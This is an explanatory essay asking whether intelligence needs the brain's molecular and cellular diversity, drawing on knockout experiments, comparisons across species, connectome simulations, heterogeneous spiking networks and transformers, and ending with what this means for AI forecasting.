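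### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would remove the part and also supply its proposed job in another way. For Kv4.2, it might run as follows:

1. Delete the gene in the forebrain of adult mice, so that the brain develops normally and the rest of the body keeps the channel.
2. Record from the neurons to confirm that the current has gone and to see whether other currents have grown.
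3. In another group of mice with the same deletion, add a substitute, such as an unrelated potassium channel engineered to open and close at a similar speed.
4. Compare both groups with normal mice, using at least 64 animals in each and tasks chosen in advance. These should include learning a new rule and combining facts learned separately, as well as simple memory.
5. Repeat the tests in old and stressed mice, and let some of the animals compete in pens.

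If deleting Kv4.2 impaired learning and the substitute restored it, the brain would need the channel's function but not that particular channel. If the substitute restored the neurons' firing but not learning, Kv4.2 must do something beyond its proposed function. If learning stayed normal without any substitute or compensating current, the adult mouse brain would not need the channel for the abilities tested.

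Removing one gene at a time still can't test whether cognition needs diversity, because overlapping parts may each be dispensable even when all of them together are not. This is common in yeast. In 2016, Michael Costanzo and colleagues tested most pairs of yeast genes and found about 550,000 pairs in which losing both did more harm than the two separate losses predict. A direct test in mice would require replacing a whole family of channels with one or two of its members, retuning their levels so that neurons fired normally, and then measuring learning. Nobody has done this across a mammal's brain, and the retuning alone would be very difficult.

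If the simplified mice learned and solved problems as well as normal mice, that result alone would show that those abilities do not require the diversity. If they learned badly, the result would be less informative, because other kinds of brain or machine might still manage without it.

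## Whether diversity tracks intelligence across species

Experiments on mice can show only what a mouse brain depends on. Comparing species allows two further tests. If intelligence needs each of the brain's parts, cleverer animals should have more kinds of parts than less clever ones, and animals that evolved intelligence separately should have the same parts.

A simple organism with many kinds of parts is only weak evidence against the idea that intelligence needs biological diversity, because a part can be necessary for intelligence without being enough to produce it. An intelligent animal that lacks those parts would be much stronger evidence against it.

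### Potassium channels in a single cell

Paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims in ponds. It has no neurons, but its membrane is electrically excitable, and it backs away from obstacles. *Microbial K Channels*, a 2005 survey of sequenced genomes, counts 298 potassium channel genes in Paramecium, "some three times" the human number. The survey put vertebrates at about 100 genes each. Current lists have 70 to 80 human genes for the pore-forming parts of these channels, so the ratio is closer to four to one.

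Some of the 298 genes might do little, since the count includes any sequence that looks like a potassium channel. But when researchers tested 15 of them at random, the cell transcribed them all. Researchers have also used electrical recordings to distinguish at least six kinds of potassium current in the cell.

Whole-genome duplication explains part of Paramecium's total of 298 channel genes. *Gene expression in a paleopolyploid* (Arnaiz, Goût and colleagues, 2010) describes at least three such duplications. Of the genes present before the latest one, 51% still have two copies. If channel genes followed that average, the ancestor had about 200 of them (298 ÷ 1.51), which is still more than twice the human number.

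Other single-celled organisms have very few potassium channel genes. The cellular slime mould, whose cells crawl together to form a many-celled slug, has three, and the survey identified none in fission yeast. The number of these genes in an organism is therefore a poor guide to how complicated its behaviour is.

### Channel families that grew more than once

Animals show a similar mismatch. According to *Physiology and Evolution of Voltage-Gated Calcium Channels in Early Diverging Animal Phyla*, vertebrates have ten genes for voltage-gated calcium channels. A sea anemone has six, which arose through separate duplications, while insects, roundworms and molluscs have three. The anemone has a nerve net and no brain. Honeybees, with half as many of these genes, can learn to tell whether two things are the same or different and apply the rule to new things.

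Potassium channels in the anemone's relatives are just as varied. *Genome-Scale Analysis Reveals Extensive Diversification of Voltage-Gated K+ Channels in Stem Cnidarians* (Lara, Simonson and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of more than 40 voltage-gated potassium channel genes per species in cnidarians, the group that includes anemones and jellyfish. Humans have roughly 40. The freshwater polyp Hydra has 19 genes in the Shaker subfamily alone, according to *Expanded Functional Diversity of Shaker K+ Channels in Cnidarians*, while humans have eight.

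The octopus is the more serious problem for the first prediction. Octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids, yet they have only three of these calcium channel genes if they follow the pattern of other molluscs. But the number of genes understates the variety of proteins, because octopuses and squid edit their RNA at tens of thousands of places, including many in channel genes, so one gene can yield several slightly different channels. The octopus genome also has 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons recognise one another, which is more than twice as many as mammals have. The octopus therefore has plenty of molecular variety, though some of it is in different places from ours.

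Liebeskind, Hillis and Zakon (2015), in *Convergence of ion channel genome content in early animal evolution*, traced when ion channel gene families grew and shrank across the animal kingdom. They found no large expansion at the points where nervous systems are thought to have begun. Complexity grew gradually, and many separate rounds of gene gain and loss followed. Animals with nervous systems have broadly similar sets of channel types, and may have evolved them independently.

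Several lineages expanded similar channel families, which is some of the better evidence that channel variety is useful. Drift and lock-in could explain why one lineage kept its duplicates, but they explain less well why several lineages made similar expansions. Liebeskind and his co-authors suggest that these expansions may mark growing complexity in nervous systems. However, the animals that benefited include anemones and jellyfish, so the benefit seems to come from having any nervous system, even in animals most people would not call intelligent.

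### A worm with a type for every three neurons

The adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers sort them by shape and connections into 118 classes, many of which consist of one left and one right cell. Researchers later found that gene activity also distinguishes these classes.

| Animal | Neurons | Neuron types counted | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 118 | about 3 |
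| Mouse | about 70 million | 5,205 | about 13,000 |
| Human | about 86 billion | at most 3,313 | at least 26 million |

The surveys used different methods, so the middle column can't support a precise comparison, but the overall trend is clear. A mouse has over 200,000 times as many neurons as the worm and about 44 times as many types, so the two nervous systems differ mostly in the number of cells.

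The worm also has around 150 neuropeptide genes, compared with about a hundred in a mammal, although about 40 of them belong to the insulin family, which has ten members in humans. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of which neurons can signal to which others by peptide. The team combined data on which cells make each peptide, which cells have matching receptors, and which peptides and receptors fit together in biochemical tests. The network is dense and has no single centre, and researchers had hardly studied several of its most connected neurons.

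One plausible reason for the worm's chemical variety is that it has so few neurons. The same 302 neurons have to handle feeding, egg-laying and escape. Peptides, which also reach neurons that share no synapse with the cell releasing them, may let the same wiring produce different behaviour at different times. If so, chemical variety partly makes up for a lack of neurons, and one would not expect it to rise steadily with intelligence.

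### Two ways to build a clever forebrain

The second prediction is about animals that evolved intelligence separately. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Ravens plan ahead and crows use tools, yet birds have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that mammals use for much of their perception and reasoning. Most of a bird's pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, is made up of unlayered clumps of neurons.

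Birds and mammals process sensory signals through similar brain circuits. In both groups, one set of neurons receives the signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the structures containing the circuit grow from different regions in the two groups, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes studies published in February 2025 that tested both ideas.

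Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), labelled newly formed cells in chick embryos at three stages and tracked where they ended up. In the largest part of the bird pallium, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The bird's circuit also grows from an embryonic region that in mice mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. Gene activity in inhibitory neurons matched well between chicks and mice, but only one group of early excitatory neurons showed a similar match.

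*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) presents an atlas of the adult chicken pallium made from 91,829 cells. The team found 109 inhibitory and 120 excitatory clusters, then compared them with cells from mice and lizards using three matching methods.

| Cells in the chicken pallium | Closest match in mice | Match in lizards |
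|---|---|---|
| Nearly all groups of inhibitory neurons | Clear | Mostly clear |
| Excitatory neurons in two parts of the hippocampus | Clear | Clear |
| One group in the mesopallium, a region that combines signals | Clear, in the claustrum and deep cortex | Clear |
| Neurons that receive sensory signals in the nidopallium, a region below it | The cortex for smell | A sensory region of the pallium |
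| The largest group of other excitatory neurons | Weak | Partial |

Some researchers had thought the bird neurons in the fourth row were equivalent to those in layer 4 of the neocortex, which do the same job, but the bird neurons' gene activity looks more like that of cells that process smells. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types".

Both studies used chickens, which are considered less intelligent than crows, so the conclusion about clever birds depends on their pallium having much the same cells. The claim of separate evolution also depends partly on how researchers decide which cells were inherited from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count only cells that develop in the same way, while other researchers go by gene activity in the mature cell. But most of the excitatory neurons differ on both measures, so the choice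 affects only a few cases.

### What a shared cell type shows

Shared inhibitory cell types in the bird and mammal forebrains would be weaker evidence that intelligence needs them if both groups inherited them from a common ancestor. Lizards have most of the same types, so the ancestor of all three groups probably had them too, and birds and mammals count as one origin of these cells rather than two. Birds and mammals also both inherited haemoglobin and a backbone, which doesn't show that intelligence needs either.

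The pattern is still informative because the excitatory neurons had the same 320 million years in which to change, and many of them did. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues infer that the inhibitory types are crucial to these circuits. They may be right, and inhibitory types are probably the best candidates for neurons that any vertebrate brain needs for cognition. But a type could also stay the same because losing it causes seizures or because many other cells have come to depend on it, and lizards would need it for the same reasons.

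Stronger evidence would be a part that was absent from the common ancestor and evolved separately in each intelligent lineage. The forebrain studies found this for the three-station circuit, but much less so for its cells. A third study, also reported by Quanta Magazine, found that mice, chickens and humans still share some inherited stretches of DNA that influence how these forebrain regions develop.

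Octopuses are a more distant comparison, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Their brains look very different from ours, but they also consist of neurons that use sodium channels to fire spikes. UT Austin's *Sodium Channels Evolved Before Animals' Nervous Systems, Research Shows* describes the discovery of sodium channel genes in a single-celled relative of animals, so both lineages could have inherited the channels from that ancestor.

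### Cell types found in primates and people

One type of neuron offered evidence linking new cell types to cleverer animals, but it now looks like an old type that became common in primates. In 2020 Fenna Krienen, Steven McCarroll and colleagues compared inhibitory neurons from humans, macaques, marmosets, ferrets and mice. In the striatum they found a type that makes up almost 30% of inhibitory interneurons (neurons that connect only to others nearby) in humans and marmosets, with no apparent counterpart in mice or ferrets. Emily Corrigan, Alex Pollen and colleagues later studied developing animals and found the same class in pigs and ferrets, along with a rare population in adult mice.

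Human and mouse cortex differ in their cell types. In 2018 Eszter Boldog, Gábor Tamás and colleagues described "rosehip" cells, inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer of human cortex with no known match in mice. In 2021 Jim Berg and colleagues reported five types of excitatory neuron in the upper layers of human cortex, which are thicker and more varied than in mice. The tissue came from people having brain surgery. These differences are real, but humans and mice differ in many ways besides intelligence, and nobody has removed a human cell type to see how that affects thinking.

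Von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells in two areas of the cortex, once seemed a better case of diversity tracking intelligence. Researchers found them in humans, great apes, elephants and whales, which suggested that clever animals with large brains had each evolved them. Later surveys also found them in cows, sheep and horses. In 2020, Rebecca Hodge and colleagues examined gene activity in the human cells and grouped them with a type of output neuron that mice also have.

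### How hard a human neuron is to imitate

Perhaps the special thing about human brains is what each neuron can do. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a release about a Hebrew University study in PNAS, reports that human neurons are "significantly more complex" than those of other mammals. The method is ingenious. The researchers simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons in detail, then trained a small artificial network, with three layers of 128 units, to predict each cell's spikes from its inputs. The harder the cell was to imitate, the higher its score:

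score = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

AUC measures how well the network predicted the spikes, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing. Dolan (2026) reports in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that each cell went through 12,000 ten-second simulated runs.

In Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues' preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, human cells scored 0.38 on average and rat cells 0.22. The individual scores on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs* page don't overlap, ranging from 0.31 to 0.43 for human cells and from 0.19 to 0.25 for rat cells. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network did well on both, but its error was roughly twice as large on the human cells.

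The study does not support the idea that intelligence needs many kinds of ion channel, because every model had the same spike-producing channels. The models' scores differed because of the size and branching of their dendrites and because of their synapses. The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation. Both species have NMDA receptors, but human synapses had more of them, with a steeper response to voltage. When the team gave all the cells rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank.

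The release also claims more than the experiment can show. The researchers compared humans only with rats, so the results don't show how human neurons differ from a chimpanzee's. The cells were simulations whose dendrites lacked some of the channels in real ones. A cell that is hard to imitate may not be doing anything useful, because its score is based on its responses to random input. Aizenbud and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear how the complexity of single neurons affects a whole network.

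Another simulation also suggests that neuron shape matters. *Of mice and men* (2025) reconstructed the upper layers of mouse and human cortex and found more complex networks in the human version, even though human pyramidal cells are less densely packed. The number and size of the neurons could not explain the difference.

### Neuron number and its critics

The main rival to all these explanations is that cleverer animals have more neurons in the cortex or its equivalent. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons, gorillas about 9 billion and chimpanzees perhaps 6 or 7 billion. Neuron number also helps explain the intelligence of birds. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have very densely packed neurons. A raven's brain is far smaller than a capuchin monkey's, but its pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons, roughly as many as the capuchin's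 cortex.

The behavioural evidence is more limited. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal had to go round to the open end of a transparent tube to reach food instead of grabbing at it directly. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best, though Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2017 that the number of cortical neurons predicted them even better.

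Critics have several good objections:

- **The tests are narrow.** Self-control is one ability, and an animal may fail because it sees the tube poorly or has never met anything transparent. When Can Kabadayi, Mathias Osvath and colleagues tested ravens on the tube in 2016, the birds did as well as great apes, with far fewer neurons.
- **Related species are not independent.** Apes resemble one another for many inherited reasons, so a correlation across 36 species rests on fewer than 36 separate cases.
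- **Some animals break the pattern.** A pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Honeybees learn abstract rules with about a million neurons in all.
- **The pattern is weak within our own species.** Men have on average about 16% more neocortical neurons than women, with no matching difference in average intelligence.

Neuron number is thus a rough guide to intelligence at best, though a better one than the number of channel genes, peptides or neuron types. One comparison comes close to holding neuron types constant. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad, Trygve Bakken and colleagues examined the same area of temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had highly similar cell types in similar proportions, and only a few hundred genes showed a pattern of activity found in humans alone. A longer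 list of neuron types in that area therefore does not seem to explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees. The extra neurons might, but so might a longer childhood, different connections between regions, or language and the knowledge that people pass on with it.

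## Whether machines and simplified models can do without the diversity

Every animal with a brain has many kinds of neuron, so comparing animals can't show what a brain would do without that diversity. Builders of models and machines can test this because they decide what to leave out. Neuroscientists have simulated a whole fly brain in which every neuron follows the same equation, and engineers have built networks of millions of near-identical units that now write software and prove theorems.

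### Simulated brains with one kind of neuron

The fruit fly offers the best test, because researchers have mapped the connections of its entire central brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,400 neurons that all follow one simple rule. A model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Each spike from a connected neuron raises or lowers its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the voltage then drifts back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets to −52. The neurons share the same threshold and timing, and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit their targets. The model has no ion channels, dendrites or neuropeptides, and its only adjustable number is the effect of a single synapse.

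Researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). It did in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled.

They then activated 106 cell types from the feeding region one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. In the model, 11 types drove the motor neuron, and 10 of those made real flies extend the proboscis, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 87%. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this screen. Researchers had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to low salt, but the model correctly predicted that these neurons suppress feeding.

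The model was wrong about some inhibitory cell types because its neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent cell has no effect. It also missed a type called Usnea, which flies need for normal feeding. When the team reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies fed as poorly as if the cells were silent. At least one cell type in this small circuit therefore probably depends on neuropeptide signals, which the model left out. The model also does not learn, and its successes are in predicting reflexes, mostly whether a neuron fires at all.

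Models of fly vision keep the cell types but describe each one in very little detail. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used one equation for 64 types of neuron and took their connections from the wiring diagram. Each type had its own resting voltage and its own time constant, which sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. The team found suitable values by training the whole network to judge motion in video clips, and the simulated cells then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked from the wiring alone and predicted that six visual cell types respond to the orientation of what the fly sees, which experiments had yet to confirm. If these studies are right, the fly's visual neuron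 types differ mainly in their connections, which a computer can store as numbers.

### The worm's missing signals

Wiring predicts neural activity less well in the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists have had a map of its connections since the 1980s. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them, or 6%. They also simulated responses from the wiring diagram, but these matched the measurements less well than assigning every pair the average response would have. Fitting the strength and sign of each wired connection to the data helped, but the match remained poor.

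Neuropeptides explain some of the gap. In mutant worms with impaired release of peptides and certain neuromodulators, signalling matched the wiring diagram more closely, and 53 pairs of neurons that communicate in normal worms did not communicate. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, which is fast for a peptide. But the mutants' responses still fitted the wiring badly, so something else is missing too. The simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong. The worms were also immobilised, and their strain crawls much more slowly than normal worms, so their signalling may be unusual.

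This is good evidence that a worm's nervous system uses its chemical variety, but weaker evidence that a simulation needs it. The best predictor of the worms' spontaneous activity was a model that Randi and colleagues built from the measured responses. For each pair of neurons, it had a curve describing how activity in one leads to activity in the other, and it contained no molecules. A simulation like this treats a peptide signal as one more connection. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a later, narrower model of a core set of neurons involved in crawling. Left alone, the model settled into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that other researchers had also reported.

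### Larger simulations

Simulations of mammal brains are larger but test less. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reports that a model of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons takes about 200 core-hours to simulate 10 seconds of activity, or roughly a quarter of an hour on a 768-core machine. A far more detailed model of a patch of rat cortex takes six days on 120 processors to simulate 10 minutes, about 860 times slower than real time. Neither model performs a task that would count as thinking.

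In *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware*, Kilgore, Kopsick and colleagues (2026) started with a model of CA3, a region of the hippocampus that helps to complete partial memories. They shrank it and deliberately cut its neuron types from eight to three, retuning the network ten times at each stage. All the networks stayed active and nearly all kept a strong rhythm, but activity and rhythm made up 80% of the score used to tune them. With three types, excitatory neurons produced over 90% of the spikes, compared with under 80% with all eight, and firing rates were unrealistic. Small networks with all eight types also had poor firing rates, so the smaller size was probably part of the cause. The team didn't test whether any of the networks could store a memory.

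### What it takes to replace a complex neuron

One real neuron can do more than one simple unit, so a model that leaves out biological detail needs more units to do the same work. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this well. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units for one neuron. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from one kind of receptor acting on branching dendrites, and little came from the variety of channels.

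A simpler case shows how ordinary units can imitate a special one. In a common design, an artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Suppose a task calls for a unit that squares its input instead. Adding together k ordinary units, each with its corner in a different place, gives a chain of k straight segments that can follow the curve. For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest error is

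1 / (4k²)

Ten ordinary units come within 0.0025 of the right answer, and 100 come within 0.000025. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a single layer with enough simple units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as anyone likes. The theorem doesn't establish how many units are enough or guarantee that training will find the right weights. Some functions need an enormous number of units, which is one reason engineers stack layers.

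So a network of simple units usually has to be larger to make up for the missing complexity. About 900 units per neuron is probably more than most purposes require, because this network, like the ones that imitated human and rat cells, had to reproduce responses to random input. Estimates of how much a brain computes depend heavily on the number of units assumed per neuron.

### Adding diversity to artificial networks

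Researchers can also measure the effect of diversity by building the same network with and without it. Most use spiking networks, whose units send pulses as neurons do. *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning* (Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues, 2021) compared networks in which all units had the same time constants with networks in which each unit started with its own time constants, which could change during training. *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning* (Zhang and Cui, 2025) varied three other properties: the constant background input to each unit, how strongly the rest of the network affects it, and how completely its voltage resets after a spike. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each network classified correctly.

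| Task | Uniform, Perez-Nieves and colleagues | Diverse, Perez-Nieves and colleagues | Uniform, Zhang and Cui | Diverse, Zhang and Cui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4 | 97.3 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| Hand gestures on video | 76.9 | 82.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Spoken digits | 71.7 | 81.7 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Spoken commands | 49.7 | 60.1 | 44.0 | 49.2 |

Diversity helped most with speech, where much of the information is in the timing, and hardly at all with still images of digits. This makes sense if units with different time constants can follow events of different speeds. On a set of clothing images, a diverse starting point raised the average score from 80.1% to 87.9%, largely because the uniform networks trained unreliably.

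A bigger uniform network can match a smaller diverse one. On the spoken digits, Benjamin Cramer and colleagues had already reached 83.2% with 1,024 uniform units and some artificially altered training examples, while a network of 128 units that learned its own time constants reached 82.7%. The uniform network had eight times as many units and, because every unit connects to every other, 64 times as many connections between them. Cramer's team also scored about 92% with a conventional convolutional network, whose units are all alike and don't spike. *HetSyn* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched that score with a spiking network, reaching 92.4% by giving every connection its own time constant.

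Deng and colleagues also gave their networks a memory task, which was to judge whether two cues 800 milliseconds apart were the same. Some networks with only five hidden units solved it. A recurrent version still made no errors when training could adjust only a fifth of the time constants, which suggests that a few well-placed slow connections may be enough.

There are reasons not to read too much into the gains. Zhang and Cui's most effective single change was to give each unit its own background input. Ordinary artificial networks already have this in the bias, a number that training sets for each unit. Adding more kinds of diversity didn't always help. On the spoken digits, varied background input alone gave 68.9%, and adding varied coupling gave 68.5%. Even with all three kinds, their network did slightly worse on both speech tasks than the uniform network of Perez-Nieves and colleagues,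 so the choice of neuron equation and training method mattered about as much as the diversity.

Diversity can also hinder a network. Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024), in *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, varied the threshold voltage at which model neurons fire. A group of excitatory neurons can hold a simple memory if it has two stable states, silent and active, and a brief input can switch it from one to the other. As the excitatory neurons' thresholds became more varied, the range of conditions that allow both states narrowed and then disappeared. Varying the inhibitory neurons' thresholds had the opposite effect. When these thresholds were nearly alike, the inhibitory neurons pushed the excitatory neurons into synchronised rhythms and the two states vanished, but more varied thresholds restored them. The best amount of diversity therefore depends on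 the type of cell and the task.

In all these experiments, the neurons share one equation and differ only in the numbers they use in it. For the spoken digits, the varied time constants added only 0.23% to the network's parameters, a much smaller change than building thousands of cell types. Some engineers change the equation itself. *TNLearn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches for a formula to suit a particular dataset and then builds a network from it. *NeuronSeek* (Pei, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes the search more stable and describes the accuracy of the resulting networks as "competitive" with other leading methods. But every unit in such a network shares the new formula, so the neurons differ between tasks but not within a network.

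Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, argue much more broadly that any system of cooperating parts becomes more varied as it improves, up to a limit set by the demands on it. In their model each part has a fixed amount of skill centred on one speciality, so parts have to specialise differently to cover a wide range of work. The conclusion follows partly from that assumption. The conclusion also doesn't require different kinds of parts, since identical units could come to specialise differently through training, as the units of a language model do.

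### How uniform a transformer is

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step compares the tokens with one another and updates each one with information from those most relevant to it. A feedforward step then passes each token's list through a large bank of units. According to Nicolò Fusi in Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, these units store much of the model's knowledge. The next layer repeats both steps with different weights.

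GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 feedforward units in each, or about 4.7 million in total. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the same function to the total. Companies publish less about newer models, but open models follow the same plan. Some contain several banks of units, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, but the experts also share one design.

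The units in a neural network must have different weights. If all the units in a layer started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, training would change them in the same way at every step, and the layer could never do more than a single unit. Engineers avoid this by starting with random weights, and training from there is enough to produce the differences the network needs.

Attention also removes the need for fast and slow units, because a transformer can directly access any earlier token in its input. A spiking network has to retain information about the past in signals that fade, so it benefits from having some that fade slowly.

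### What uniform units have achieved

In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of transformer models, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. It solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators marked them.

Language models also do much of the everyday programming at the companies that build them. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.

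These systems use language, write software and solve unfamiliar mathematical problems, so none of those abilities requires thousands of neuron types, a hundred neuropeptides or any ion channels. This doesn't show that uniform units are the best way to get these abilities, or that such units are enough for every other ability.

### Abilities that remain open

**Learning from little data.** The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words before adolescence. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's efficiency, because children also see, touch and move, and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but only after that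 extensive training. The diversity experiments provide little evidence about this gap. In the closest test, Perez-Nieves and colleagues played spoken digits at about a quarter of normal speed, slower than almost anything in training. The diverse networks got 47% right, around seven percentage points more than the uniform ones.

**Learning continually.** In the Microsoft Research podcast, Doug Burger describes someone who repairs an uneven basement step, stumbles on it the next time, and has adjusted by the fourth time. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that bases AI on neuroscience, adds that people can make such changes without disturbing the rest of what they know. A transformer's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use new information in its input, but loses it afterwards unless the system saves notes. Further training on new material tends to damage old skills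 unless engineers mix in old material. Ahmad attributes the brain's ability to some 100,000 cortical columns that all keep learning. Like Chen and Macosko, Ahmad thinks the cortex repeats one basic circuit, though that circuit contains several kinds of neuron.

Kilgore and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used over 1,200 megawatt-hours, while a brain running on 20 watts uses less than 20 megawatt-hours in a lifetime. A company trains a model only once, though, and can then run many copies of it. The case for diversity is strongest on energy use, because the spoken-digit networks with varied time constants matched uniform ones that had 64 times as many internal connections. Nobody has shown a similar saving in a large language model.

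Uniform units may not be the cause of these gaps. Transformers also differ from brains in how they learn, what they learn from and the hardware they run on, and any of these could explain why they need so much data or forget so easily. To show that the lack of neuron diversity is to blame, someone would have to add diversity to a capable system, change nothing else, and find that the gaps shrink.

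### Whether the diversity is hidden in the text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so a sceptic can say that they depend indirectly on neuron diversity. On this view, people developed languages, arguments and proofs over thousands of years using brains with many cell types, and a uniform network trained on the results shows only that simple units can store and recombine what diverse brains produced. Nobody has trained a machine to reason as broadly as current models do without material made by people.

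But the origin of an ability doesn't show what a system needs in order to have it. A trained model runs without neuropeptides or neuron types, even if people wrote its training text. People also learn language and mathematics from others, and a student who learns algebra from a textbook can still do algebra. Gemini could not simply have copied its olympiad proofs, because the contest sets new problems each year. The program AlphaZero learned chess from wins and losses alone, without human games, though most of life lacks the exact rules and clear winners of chess.

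The objection still holds on one point, since there is no evidence that a population of uniform machines could have invented language or mathematics without brains to learn from. AI developers today don't face that problem, because people have already written the text their models learn from.

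## What retention tells a forecaster about the features AI must copy

AI forecasters usually meet the argument from biology as an objection to short timelines, the view that very capable AI will arrive soon. Objectors argue that capable AI must be far off because the brain has some feature, such as hundreds of ion channels or the ability to learn from a few examples, that evolution took a very long time to produce and nobody knows how to build into a machine. For this argument to work, evolution's retention of the feature has to be evidence about when capable AI will arrive, as well as about what intelligence requires.

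### The complexity brake

The best-known version is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. It responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that AI would overtake people and set off runaway progress by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that faster hardware is useless without the right software, and that researchers could get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

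Their main reason was the "complexity brake", the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes the passage on the brain, in which every structure "has been precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution" for a particular purpose. A computer, by contrast, has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays.

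This holds up well as a description of neuroscience. The Allen Institute has found more clusters of brain cells as its data have grown. But evolution can keep a structure that has no particular purpose, as the yeast proton pump and the interchangeable channels of crab neurons show.

The larger problem is that the brake slows understanding, but people can often build or use things they don't understand. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, long before anyone had a good theory of how it works. Allen and Greaves thought the brake would also slow AI research, but later progress has contradicted them. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, without knowing what each weight does. The resulting systems now write software and prove theorems. AI Impacts had already complained that the essay made only qualitative claims about the pace of research, which cannot show whether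 something will arrive by a particular year.

### Brette's objection to the brain as a computer

The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a more basic objection in *The brain, in theory*, a summary of his 2026 book. He objects that neuroscience borrows its main ideas from engineering and treats biology as mere "implementation", as if this were beyond reasonable dispute. He is criticizing theories of the brain, not forecasts, but if he is right, a forecaster can't assume that engineers could leave out the brain's chemistry and keep its computation.

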